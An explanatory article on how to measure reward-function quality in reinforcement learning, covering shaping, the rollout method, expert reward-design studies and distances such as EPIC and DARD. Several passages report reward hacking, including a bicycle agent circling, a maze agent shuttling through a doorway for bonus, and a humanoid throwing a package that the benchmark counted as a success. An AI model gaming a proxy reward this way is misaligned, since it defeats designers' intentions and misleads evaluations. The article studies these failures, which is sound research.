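# Measuring how well a reward function guides an agent to its goal

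## What does a reward function do for an agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each step, a rule called the reward function gives the agent a number, its reward, and training changes the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward in total. Engineers have trained Go programs, walking robots and large language models this way, and each time they first had to turn an aim, such as "give helpful answers", into a reward function.

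Reward design often goes wrong. An agent can become very good at collecting a badly chosen reward without doing anything its designers wanted, or it can learn nothing from a reward that describes their aim perfectly. Measuring the quality of a reward function would help with both problems. Any such measure depends on what a reward function is supposed to do and what happens when it does that badly.

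### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. A transition rule T(s' | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A starting distribution gives the probability that the agent begins in each state. The reward function R(s, a, s') gives a number for each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

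The agent's policy, π(a | s), is its rule for choosing actions: the probability of taking action a in state s. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

g = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Since chance plays a part, the score of a policy is its expected return, G(π) = E[g], the average over all the trajectories it might produce. An optimal policy π* is one with the highest expected return (there may be several). The regret of any other policy is the return it gives up by comparison:

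Regret(π) = G(π*) − G(π)

Regret can be used to compare two reward functions. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) takes the policy that is optimal for one function and measures how much return it loses under the other. If the other function expresses what the designers want, that loss is the return they give up by training on the wrong reward.

### Specifying and guiding

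A reward function specifies which behaviour counts as best and guides the agent's learning towards that behaviour. A maze illustrates how a reward function can do one of these much better than the other.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) uses a seven-by-seven grid divided by walls into four rooms. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right, but one time in ten a different move happens instead. The reward is 10 for the final step out of the goal corner and 0 for everything else, with a discount factor of γ = 0.95. Ignoring the random moves, a route with 12 moves before that last step has a return of 10 × 0.95¹² ≈ 5.4, and a route with 20 moves has a return of about 3.6. Discounting therefore gives the shorter route a higher return, even though the reward function has no term for speed.

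This reward specifies the task well but gives the agent almost no guidance. Only one of the 196 combinations of cell and move earns a reward. Until the agent happens to find it, every trajectory scores 0 and no move looks better than any other. In another of Devidze's tasks, where the agent has to pick up a key before heading for the goal, it failed to learn at all from the goal-only reward. Such rewards combine two difficulties: the target is small, and the reward comes long after most of the moves that earned it. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026), an analysis of a simple pursuit task, attributes slow learning to the small target rather than the delay.

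The obvious remedy is a bonus for progress. Devidze designed one by hand, choosing five cells by a score that favours the entrances to rooms and giving +1 there for the right move and −1 for any other. The agent learned inferior behaviour. This can happen if the cell beyond a doorway carries no bonus or penalty. The agent can then step through for +1, step back for nothing and repeat, collecting 1 on every second move. Repeated forever, this has a discounted value of 1/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3, which is more than the agent would get from the exit even if it were already standing there. So the bonus gives plenty of guidance, but it makes moving back and forth through the doorway the best behaviour.

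In the best-known real case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent learning to ride a bicycle for driving towards the goal but forgot to penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

Sutton and Barto's standard introduction to reinforcement learning advises using the reward to specify the goal and guiding the agent by other means. They write that a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that practitioners seldom follow this advice, because agents have such difficulty learning from rewards given only on success. It also notes that Sutton and Barto depart from the advice themselves by giving one of the agents in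 their book an exploration bonus. Of 24 practitioners surveyed for the paper, 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error, which typically means adjusting a single function until it both specifies the goal and guides the agent.

Even experts often write reward functions that don't match their intentions. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world, and 53% wrote reward functions whose optimal policy was not the one they intended. The experts typically treated reward as a grade for each move, but the agent maximizes the sum of those grades. The doorway bonus is an example of the same mistake. Going through the door is a good move and may deserve its +1, but the agent keeps earning the bonus when it goes through again, even though the repeated trips don't add the same value.

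### True rewards and proxies

The true reward is the function that would exactly express the designers' ultimate goal. In a toy maze, the designers know it because they define the task. For most real tasks nobody can write it down, and sometimes it does not exist. Abel, Ho, Littman and colleagues proved that no Markov reward function can capture certain tasks. For example, a robot might be required to turn left at every junction or right at every junction, but never mix the two. Any reward that makes both policies optimal must make left and right equally good at each junction, so every mixture is optimal too. Adding the robot's earlier turns to the state solves the problem in this example. Work on measuring rewards mostly assumes that a true reward exists, whether or not anyone can access it.

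The agent trains on a proxy for the true reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when the agent gains proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward, as in the bicycle example.

Designers write many proxies by hand. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common simulated walker that earns reward for staying up and moving forward, and pays a penalty for the effort its controls use. Rewards for driving are harder to design. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications and judged that 13 had mixed hints about how to drive into the reward, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from doing so when it should, such as to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

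A second source of reward functions is people's behaviour and judgements. A learning algorithm can infer a reward from demonstrations, from goal states that someone selects, or from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. The result is a reward model, usually a neural network. Developers of language models have relied heavily on reward models built from human comparisons. But the data never determine a single reward function. For example, no number of demonstrations can distinguish two reward functions that produce the same expert behaviour, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

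Language models now write rewards too, typically as program code that runs inside a simulator. Eureka, a system from 2023, has a language model propose several reward functions, trains an agent on each, keeps the best and asks the model to improve on them. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compares Eureka with hand-written rewards and with the paper's own system, which also examines video of the trained agent. Both systems used GPT-5, and both systems' rewards outperformed the human-designed ones on 12 tabletop tasks and on 4 tasks with a simulated humanoid. But when the instruction was to push a package gently to a target, the humanoid trained on Eureka's reward threw it there, and the benchmark counted this as a success because the package reached the target.

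### Different numbers, same behaviour

Comparing a proxy with the true reward number by number is a poor test, because functions with quite different numbers can specify the same behaviour. Positive rescaling is a simple example. Multiplying every reward by 3 triples every return, so the best policy stays the same.

The less obvious case is potential-based shaping, which comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which one can picture as a height. Then add the discounted change in height to the reward for each step:

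R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

To find what this does to the return, write out the added terms for the first three steps, each with its discount:

- Step one adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀).
- Step two adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁).
- Step three adds γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

The γΦ(s₁) from step one cancels against step two, the γ²Φ(s₂) from step two cancels against step three, and so on down the line. After n steps all that remains is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the γⁿ term shrinks to nothing as the trajectory goes on, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the start state, and the policy has no influence over where the agent starts:

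G'(π) = G(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

Every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, so the policies keep their ranking and the optimal ones stay optimal. Regret does not change either, since it is a difference between two returns.

In an undiscounted example from Klassen's slides, a bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row. Each move earns −1, and moving from the last position to the goal earns 100. If every forward move also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward and back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so shuttling back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Suppose the bonus is instead the change in a potential, which is 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row and 9 at the goal. Moving forward along the row still gains 3, but moving backward loses 3. The round trip then earns −2, as it did without a bonus, and every route from the start to the goal gains the same total bonus of 9. This rewards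 progress as the first bonus was meant to, and a well-chosen potential can also speed up learning.

With discounting, the shaping terms around a loop no longer cancel exactly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can earn shaping reward, though people sometimes say that a loop earns none. With negative potentials, even a whole loop can earn a positive total. For example, if an agent leaves a state of potential −10 and returns to it two steps later, with γ = 0.95, the shaping terms add up to about 0.98. The agent still gains nothing by looping, because the terms total 10 over any endless trajectory from that state.

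When episodes end, the potential must be zero in all terminal states, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states. Otherwise, a run that stops after n steps leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which the agent can influence by choosing where and when to stop. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best unless more is known about the environment.

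Gleave and colleagues put shaping and rescaling together and call two bounded reward functions equivalent when

R_B(s, a, s') = λR_A(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for some positive λ and some bounded potential. Equivalent functions have the same optimal policies whatever the transition rule and wherever the agent starts.

They can look different. In the maze, suppose the exit is the only way a run can end, and the potential is 10 everywhere inside and 0 outside. Each ordinary step then gains 0.95 × 10 − 10 = −0.5, and the last step is worth 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The reward of 10 at the exit has been replaced by a penalty of 0.5 for each ordinary step. The return drops from 5.4 to −4.6 for the 12-move route and from 3.6 to −6.4 for the 20-move route, so the gap between them is still 1.8.

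### Three actions

Conversely, two reward functions can lead to the same behaviour in one environment without being equivalent. Suppose a delivery robot makes only one choice, so its return is a single reward. It can hand the parcel to the customer, leave it with a neighbour several doors down, or drop it in the road outside the customer's house.

| Action | True reward | Proxy P | Proxy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
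| A: hand to the customer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: leave with the neighbour | 0.6 | 0 | 0.01 |
| C: drop in the road | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

A designer might create P by rewarding the robot according to how close the parcel ends up to the customer. While all three actions are available, a robot that maximises P chooses A. Its true return is 1 and its regret is 0, and an observer could not distinguish it from a robot trained on the true reward.

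Then the customer goes out, and A is no longer possible. The robot now chooses C, worth 0, over B, worth 0.6. Its regret is 0.6, the largest possible with these two actions, even though P has not changed. Gleave and colleagues describe this reversal without the numbers. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned the order A, C, B, and the error does no harm until A is unavailable.

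Q ranks the actions correctly, so a robot that maximises it chooses A, or B if A is unavailable, and has no regret in either case. But Q understates the difference between the neighbour and the road, putting it at 0.01 when the true difference is 0.6.

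## What must a measure of reward quality capture?

Researchers usually judge a reward function by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method (a rollout is one run of a policy). The parcel robot trained on P would pass this test as long as customers stayed at home.

Designers want good behaviour, so it makes sense to judge a reward function by how an agent trained on it behaves. But that behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm, the algorithm's settings and the environment, and the experimenter sees only the combined result. The ways this method fails suggest what a better measure would need to do.

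### The reward or the learner?

If a trained agent behaves badly, the reward may be wrong, or it may be right and the algorithm may have failed to find a good policy. Gleave and colleagues call the second case a false negative. The goal-only reward in Devidze's maze with the key is an example.

Booth and colleagues tested how much a reward function's measured quality depends on the learner. Their task, Hungry-Thirsty, uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, and its true score is the number of steps it spends not hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

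Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values and dropped the combinations that obviously favour drinking forever, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the reward functions by the true score the agents collected during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Changing the learning rate (how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates) from 0.25 to 0.05 gave a τ of only 0.11, and changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave 0.07. Agents trained on one reward function collected a true score of about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99.

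The discount results are harder to interpret than the others because the discount factor is part of the definition of return, so changing it can change which policy is optimal under a reward function. Some of the reshuffling may therefore come from a change in the specification rather than a failure of learning.

Comparing different algorithms avoids this problem. Booth and colleagues did this with four algorithms and 107 reward functions written by human experts, all correct for at least the easier layouts of the grid. Five of the six pairs of algorithms gave a τ between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth gave 0.25. In the most striking case, a reward function scored 232,055 with one algorithm (DDQN) and 107 with another (A2C). In 30 further runs, the scores were roughly 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large, though smaller, as tends to happen when a case is picked for being extreme. Noise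 also pulls τ towards zero, and each average came from only ten runs, so the true agreement between the rankings may be somewhat higher.

The 30 experts came from four US research universities, and 17 were PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, yet 97% of the experts added some guidance to that score. The experts tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each.

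Booth and colleagues then used three standard algorithms to retrain agents on every reward function each participant had tried. They counted a participant's final choice as overfitted if a reward function that the participant had discarded beat it by more than 20,000 points with at least one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was correct in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One of them discarded a reward function that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

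The 68% probably includes some mild cases, because one algorithm out of three was enough for a case to count, and 20,000 points over 5,000 training episodes is a difference of only four steps per episode. Still, an experimenter who tests a reward with one learner clearly finds out how well the two work together, and may learn little about the reward itself.

### Success in one environment

Good behaviour in an easy layout can also hide a flaw in the reward function that appears in a harder one. In Booth and colleagues' study, most of the experts who specified the wrong behaviour did so only in the harder layouts. Of the submitted reward functions, 83% were correct with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 47% were correct with them in opposite corners. One participant's function gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 for being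 both. Under this function, the agent does better by fetching food if it is nearby. When the food is at the far end, the agent will more often than not become thirsty on the way and have to walk back at −0.05 a step, so the best policy is to stay at the water and drink.

Two reward functions can have the same best policy when an agent's moves always succeed but different ones when they sometimes fail, even if the layout stays the same. Gleave and colleagues constructed such a pair for a three-by-three grid. If the agent sometimes slips, only one of the functions makes it worth accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a penalty of 4. An experimenter who tested only the case where every move succeeds could wrongly conclude that the two functions were equivalent.

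### A fresh agent

Another problem arises when an agent and its reward model train together, as they often do. People compare trajectories the agent produces, the comparisons update the reward model, and the agent trains on the updated model. Researchers then typically report how well this agent performs, which doesn't show whether the finished reward model could train a new agent from scratch. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They used simulated tasks with a known true reward, and generated the comparisons from that reward instead of collecting them from people.

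One task was HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose true reward increases with speed and decreases with effort. Each reward model received 2,000 comparisons, but the first agent trained for different lengths of time while supplying the trajectories, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, McKinney and colleagues trained ten reward models and then five fresh agents on each. When the first agent trained for longer, it ran better, but the fresh agents trained on the resulting reward models ran worse.

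They hypothesize that a well-trained agent supplies mostly examples of good running, so the reward model has little data on how bad running turns into good running, which is where a beginner needs guidance. The data fit this hypothesis: comparisons from an 8-million-step run clustered at high true rewards, while those from a 1-million-step run were spread widely.

Gleave and colleagues had seen something similar in a simulated maze. The agents produced alongside two of their reward models scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as an agent trained on the true reward (−5.2), but new agents trained on the same two models scored −27.3 and −30.7.

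In a second experiment by McKinney and colleagues, a wall with a narrow gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inner and an outer half, and the agent should stay in the inner half. The first agent mostly does so, so the comparisons contain little about the outer half. A neural network can therefore give high scores there by accident, and a fresh agent may pursue them. When the reward model was a single network, some fresh agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. When it was the average of five networks, every fresh agent did at least as well as the first one. The first agents performed about the same in both cases, so one could not tell from their behaviour which reward models were sound.

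These tasks are small, and McKinney and colleagues caution that averaging networks or training the first agent less may not help at larger scale. In a simpler grid, longer training did not harm the fresh agents.

In general, a check can only find errors in the situations it covers. Researchers call this set of situations, and the weight each one gets, the coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a reward function called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where the reward is higher than at the real goal. On the situations that a random agent or an expert visits, Mirage is almost indistinguishable from the true reward. Mixing the two kinds of behaviour led to visits to the spot, which exposed the error. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, as badly as agents trained on the worst reward models.

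A held-out test set, the usual safeguard in machine learning, has the same weakness. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a test can only show that a reward model is accurate on one distribution of data, and that an agent optimising the reward will move away from that distribution.

### The price of a training run

The rollout method also needs a full training run for every candidate, and usually several, because results vary by chance. Booth and colleagues cut their set from 5,196 reward functions to 107 because an agent took between 3 and 11 minutes to train with the neural-network algorithms. At three minutes each, ten runs for each of the 5,196 functions with one algorithm would have taken a single machine 108 days, even though the environment is only a tiny grid. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rejects the rollout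 method for its longer and more complex tasks for this reason. It instead compares how the learned and true rewards rank a set of trajectories.

Human designers can also spend time training agents on faulty reward functions. In a study reported in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), non-experts wrote reward functions for a simulated robot arm that had to open a cabinet. They trained an agent, looked at videos and learning curves, and revised their functions. Two of the reward functions still had the wrong sign on the distance term, so the robot earned reward for moving away from the cabinet. Comparing the reward at a position near the cabinet with the reward at one far from it would have revealed the mistake without any training.

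A measure can take a lot of computation even if it doesn't require a training run. When Gleave and colleagues compared reward functions in a very simple task, a point moving along a line, one of their baseline distances took 31 hours to compute. A rough version of EPIC, the distance they recommend, took 17 seconds. But according to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), computing EPIC properly requires access to every transition, which is feasible only in small environments.

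### Subtracting one reward from another

If the true reward is available, the simplest way to evaluate another reward function without training an agent is to calculate the distance between the two, by squaring their difference in every situation, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Skalse and colleagues give two reasons why this fails, and the parcel robot can illustrate both.

Multiplying the true rewards (1, 0.6 and 0) by 100 gives an equivalent reward function, but its distance from the original is about 115. Multiplying them by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two functions that are only about 0.02 apart, but the best action is handing over the parcel under the first and dropping it in the road under the second. The effects of positive rescaling and potential-based shaping must therefore be removed before reward functions are compared.

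A measure of reward quality must also show how much two reward functions differ, because a test for exact equivalence would reject practically every reward model, including very good ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a distance that ranges from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

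Such a number is useful only if it tells designers how much they stand to lose. Skalse and colleagues make this precise for a given environment. Consider every pair of policies where the proxy scores the second at least as high as the first, so that training on the proxy might move the agent from the first to the second. Let W be the largest true return that such a move can cost, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. They want a distance d for which, with some positive constants L and U,

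L × d ≤ W ≤ U × d

The right-hand inequality means that a small distance guarantees a small loss. The left-hand one means that a large distance always indicates a real danger, so designers won't reject harmless reward functions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes these as the absence of false positives and of false negatives.

Proxy Q is a poor reward by this standard, even though it ranks the robot's three actions correctly. A robot that always leaves the parcel with the neighbour has an expected reward of 0.01 under Q. If it instead hands the parcel to the customer one time in a hundred and drops it in the road the other 99 times, its expected reward under Q is still 0.01, but its true return falls from 0.6 to 0.01. So W is at least 0.59, even though a robot that fully maximises Q has no regret. This matters if training might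 stop before the robot fully maximises Q. The regret guarantee in Gleave and colleagues covers only optimal policies, whereas the one in Skalse and colleagues also covers partly trained agents.

### Requirements in conflict

The last two of the eight requirements come from the purpose of reward functions. Designers usually lack the true reward, so a measure that needs it is of little use outside benchmarks. Designers also want a reward that agents can learn from quickly. Yu and colleagues ask that reward models make the policy easier to optimise as well as match the true objective.

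| Requirement | What the measure should do |
|---|---|
| Invariance | Give equivalent reward functions the same score |
| Degrees | Grade errors by size |
| Link to regret | Be low when little true return is at risk, and high only when much is |
| Coverage | Include the situations that a trained agent will reach |
| Validity elsewhere | Hold in environments other than the test environment |
| Affordability | Cost much less than training an agent on each candidate |
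| No true reward | Work from information that designers have |
| Learning speed | Distinguish rewards that agents learn from quickly from those that they learn from slowly |

No single number can meet all eight, because invariance and learning speed conflict. A goal-only reward for a maze and a well-shaped version of it are equivalent, so an invariant measure must give them the same score, but an agent may learn far faster from the second. Even rescaling can matter in practice, since, as McKinney and colleagues note, the right learning rate depends on the scale of the reward. One could report two numbers or give up one of the aims. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* takes the second option, concentrating on whether a reward is aligned and leaving aside whether it can train a policy.

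Requiring a distance to track regret conflicts with requiring it to be valid in other environments. Gleave and colleagues imagine an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does. All policies then earn the same expected return, so even a terrible reward function causes no regret. No distance can therefore satisfy the left-hand inequality in every environment. Skalse and colleagues propose STARC, a family of distances that satisfies both inequalities, but only for an environment whose transitions one can at least sample. They don't consider this a serious limitation, because one can use the transitions of whichever environment the agent will work in. That is reasonable for a robot moving to a second known factory, but it helps less when designers don't know where the agent will end up.

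The ideal set of situations to check is the one that agents trained on the two rewards would visit, but finding it requires the training run that the measure was supposed to avoid. Gleave and colleagues instead recommend covering a broad range of plausible situations. This worked on Mirage because their mixture happened to include the remote spot.

A measure that doesn't use the true reward is less closely linked to regret, because regret is a loss of true return. Human rankings can stand in for the true reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), compares a domain expert's rankings with those a reward function produces. Gleave and colleagues suggest carefully building one stand-in reward from a large set of human data. If the stand-in is within a distance ε of the true reward, any candidate's distance from the true reward is at most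 its distance from the stand-in plus ε, but using this bound still requires establishing ε. They also suggest looking for clusters of similar reward models produced by different methods, arguing that larger clusters are more likely to be correct. A large cluster is weak evidence of correctness if the methods all learned from the same mistaken judgements.

The deepest conflict is between a measure that is independent of any agent and one that is useful for a particular agent. After the Hungry-Thirsty results, an agent-independent measure looks like the obvious remedy. Yet Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that an agent can sometimes reach high true reward sooner by training on an incorrect reward than on the true one. They study policy gradient, the usual kind of algorithm for training language models with reinforcement learning. In a simplified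 setting with one prompt and unrelated outputs, the agent's preference for an output grows at the rate

probability of the output × (its reward − the current average reward)

A mediocre output that the agent already produces often can therefore gain ground faster than an excellent one that it rarely produces.

Suppose the parcel robot starts by handing the parcel to the customer 5% of the time, leaving it with the neighbour 25% of the time and dropping it in the road 70% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.2. Its preference for the customer grows at 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 and its preference for the neighbour at 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, so at first it mainly learns to leave the parcel with the neighbour. Under Q, the average is about 0.05, so the preference for the customer grows at about 0.047 while the preference for the neighbour shrinks at about 0.011. Q understates the neighbour's value, which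 made it a poor reward by the standard of W, but that understatement steers this robot towards the best action.

Shang and colleagues prove that if the best output is rare enough at the start, training on the true reward can delay the agent arbitrarily long compared with training on a reward that gives the mediocre output the lowest score. A measure of distance from the true reward can never show this advantage, because the true reward is always at distance zero. Which reward is better also depends on the agent's initial behavior, since the same change to the reward would do little good for a robot that already hands over most parcels.

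A measure could take the agent into account without training it. Shang and colleagues sample outputs from the starting policy and estimate their average reward. They do not count ranking errors where the wrongly favoured outputs score below that average, since training will generally not move the agent toward such outputs. Sampling takes some compute, but little compared with a training run, and the same samples can be used for many reward models. The score applies only to that starting policy, so someone who switches to a different language model has to compute it again.

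## How far is a reward function from the true one?

In benchmarks and simulated tasks, researchers usually know the true reward, so they can calculate how far a proxy is from it without training an agent. The main distances that researchers have proposed since 2020 all follow the same recipe:

1. Replace each reward function with a standard representative of its equivalence class, called its canonical form, so that functions that differ only by shaping become identical.
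2. Divide the result by its size, so that functions that differ only in scale become identical too.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The result is a pseudometric. Like an ordinary distance, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. But it can be zero for two different reward functions, as it should be when they are equivalent. Yu and colleagues consider such distances particularly suitable when a dataset already contains the true rewards.

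### The recipe for three actions

Because the parcel robot makes a single choice, we can put its rewards in canonical form by subtracting the average of the three from each. The true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 average 0.533, which leaves 0.467, 0.067 and −0.533. The L2 norm of these values (the square root of the sum of their squares) is 0.712. Dividing each value by this norm gives the first column of numbers below, and the same steps give the other two.

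| Action | True reward | Proxy P | Proxy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hand to the customer | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| B: leave with the neighbour | 0.09 | −0.75 | −0.40 |
| C: drop in the road | −0.75 | 0.09 | −0.41 |

The straight-line distance between two such columns lies between 0 and 2, and 2 means that one reward is the exact opposite of the other. P is 1.19 from the true reward and Q is 0.62 from it. Half of this distance is the Pearson distance,

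D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of rewards. With equal weight on the three actions, ρ is 0.29 for P and 0.81 for Q, so their Pearson distances are about 0.60 and 0.31. The scale takes some getting used to. Two uncorrelated reward functions are at a distance of 0.71, not 0.5, so P is not much closer to the true reward than an unrelated function would be.

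Q ranks the three actions correctly, but its distance from the true reward is not zero because it misranks policies that choose at random. Tossing a coin between A and C is worth 0.5 under both Q and the true reward, but always choosing B is worth 0.01 under Q and 0.6 under the true reward, so Q wrongly ranks the coin toss above B.

### EPIC

In a task with many steps, subtracting one average is not enough, because shaping can add a different amount in every state. Gleave and colleagues solved this problem with EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its canonical form is

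C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γb(s') − b(s) − γb₀

Here b(x) is the average reward for leaving state x when the action and the next state are drawn independently from distributions that the researcher chooses. The last term, b₀, is the average of b(x) over random states x.

To see why shaping disappears, suppose someone has added γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, and let m be the average potential of a random state. The four terms of the formula then change by these amounts:

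- R(s, a, s') changes by γΦ(s') − Φ(s).
- γb(s') changes by γ²m − γΦ(s').
- −b(s) changes by Φ(s) − γm.
- −γb₀ changes by γm − γ²m.

These sum to zero for any potential. The distance between two reward functions is then the Pearson distance between their canonical forms, calculated over a coverage distribution of transitions.

Gleave and colleagues demonstrate EPIC on four reward functions for a three-by-three grid. Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse, so EPIC puts them at distance 0 even though they look quite different. Path and Cliff have the same best policy only if the agent never slips. EPIC puts them at distance 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85, so it detects the difference without simulating a slippery grid.

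Gleave and colleagues tried two other ways to deal with shaping as baselines. The first correlates the returns of whole episodes instead of single rewards. Shaping changes an endless episode's return only by the potential of its start state, so this works if every episode starts in the same place, but it fails badly if the start varies. If both reward functions give one start state a huge potential, the returns depend almost entirely on where the episode began, and any two rewards look alike, or like opposites if the potentials have opposite signs. The second baseline searches the equivalence class of one reward for the member nearest to the other reward. Every class has members arbitrarily close to zero, because a reward can always be scaled down, so the result needs a correction, and even then it may depend on which reward comes first. In large environments, the search is only approximate,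 while EPIC's formula doesn't need one.

The distance still depends on the choice of distributions. If a state has no weight in any of them, its reward has no effect on the distance. Broad distributions also make the canonical form less sensitive to a single unusual reward. In the 49-cell maze, with equal weight on all cells and moves and γ = 0.95, changing one reward by 1 changes the adjustment to any other reward by at most about 0.005.

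### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on the return that an agent loses, according to R_A, if it follows the optimal policy for R_B:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖R_A‖₂ × D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖₂ is the L2 size of the reward function, and K describes how well the coverage distribution matches what the agents do. For each transition, K times its weight in the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at any given time. For example, if an optimal policy has a 50% chance of making a transition at its third step, and that transition has a weight of 0.001, then K must be at least 500. If the weight were zero, no K would be large enough and there would be no guarantee.

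This is the theory behind the advice to cover a broad range of plausible situations. Equal weights on all transitions always satisfy the condition, but K may then have to be as large as the number of transitions, which is 49 × 4 × 49 = 9,604 for the maze. Leaving out impossible moves brings that below about 1,000, since each move can end in only a few cells. The bound is then tighter but still loose, because the factor 16/(1 − γ) alone is 320 when γ = 0.95. The bound shows that the regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, but I would not use it to forecast a loss in practice.

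EPIC's formula doesn't involve the transition rule, so the bound applies even in environments that nobody has tested, provided the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the agents make there. Researchers still use the distance. For example, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) applies it to reward functions that language models revise over several rounds.

### Rewards for impossible moves

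EPIC's canonical form pairs every state with every other, even if an agent can't get from one to the other in one step. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* points out that a ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 pairs of start and end cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves.

Gleave and colleagues deliberately include impossible transitions, since they might be possible in another environment. This is reasonable for a reward written as a formula. But a reward model's training data contain no impossible transitions, so its values for them are more or less arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. EPIC averages the reward model's values for such transitions into every canonical reward.

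Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), has a similar formula but draws the random states from the transition rule:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γb(s') − b(s) − γj(s, s')

Now b(x) averages only over states that the agent could reach from x in one step. The last term uses j(s, s'), the average reward for going from a state that could follow s to a state that could follow s'. Shaping cancels as before. To test DARD, Wulfe and colleagues built a reward function that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and is random noise on impossible ones. In a simulated task with bouncing balls, its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and at least 0.60 under EPIC. Which answer is right depends on whether the rules of the agent's world will change, because the noise is harmless if they stay the same but may matter if they don't. Wulfe and colleagues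 accept that someone who doesn't know the transitions could justifiably call the two functions different.

DARD can still include impossible transitions. Suppose an agent in a corridor moves one cell to the right, from s to s'. The state after s may be the cell to the left of s, and the state after s' may be the cell to the right of s'. The last term of the formula then includes the reward for a three-cell jump between them. Wulfe and colleagues argue that such jumps are at least much closer to real moves than EPIC's are.

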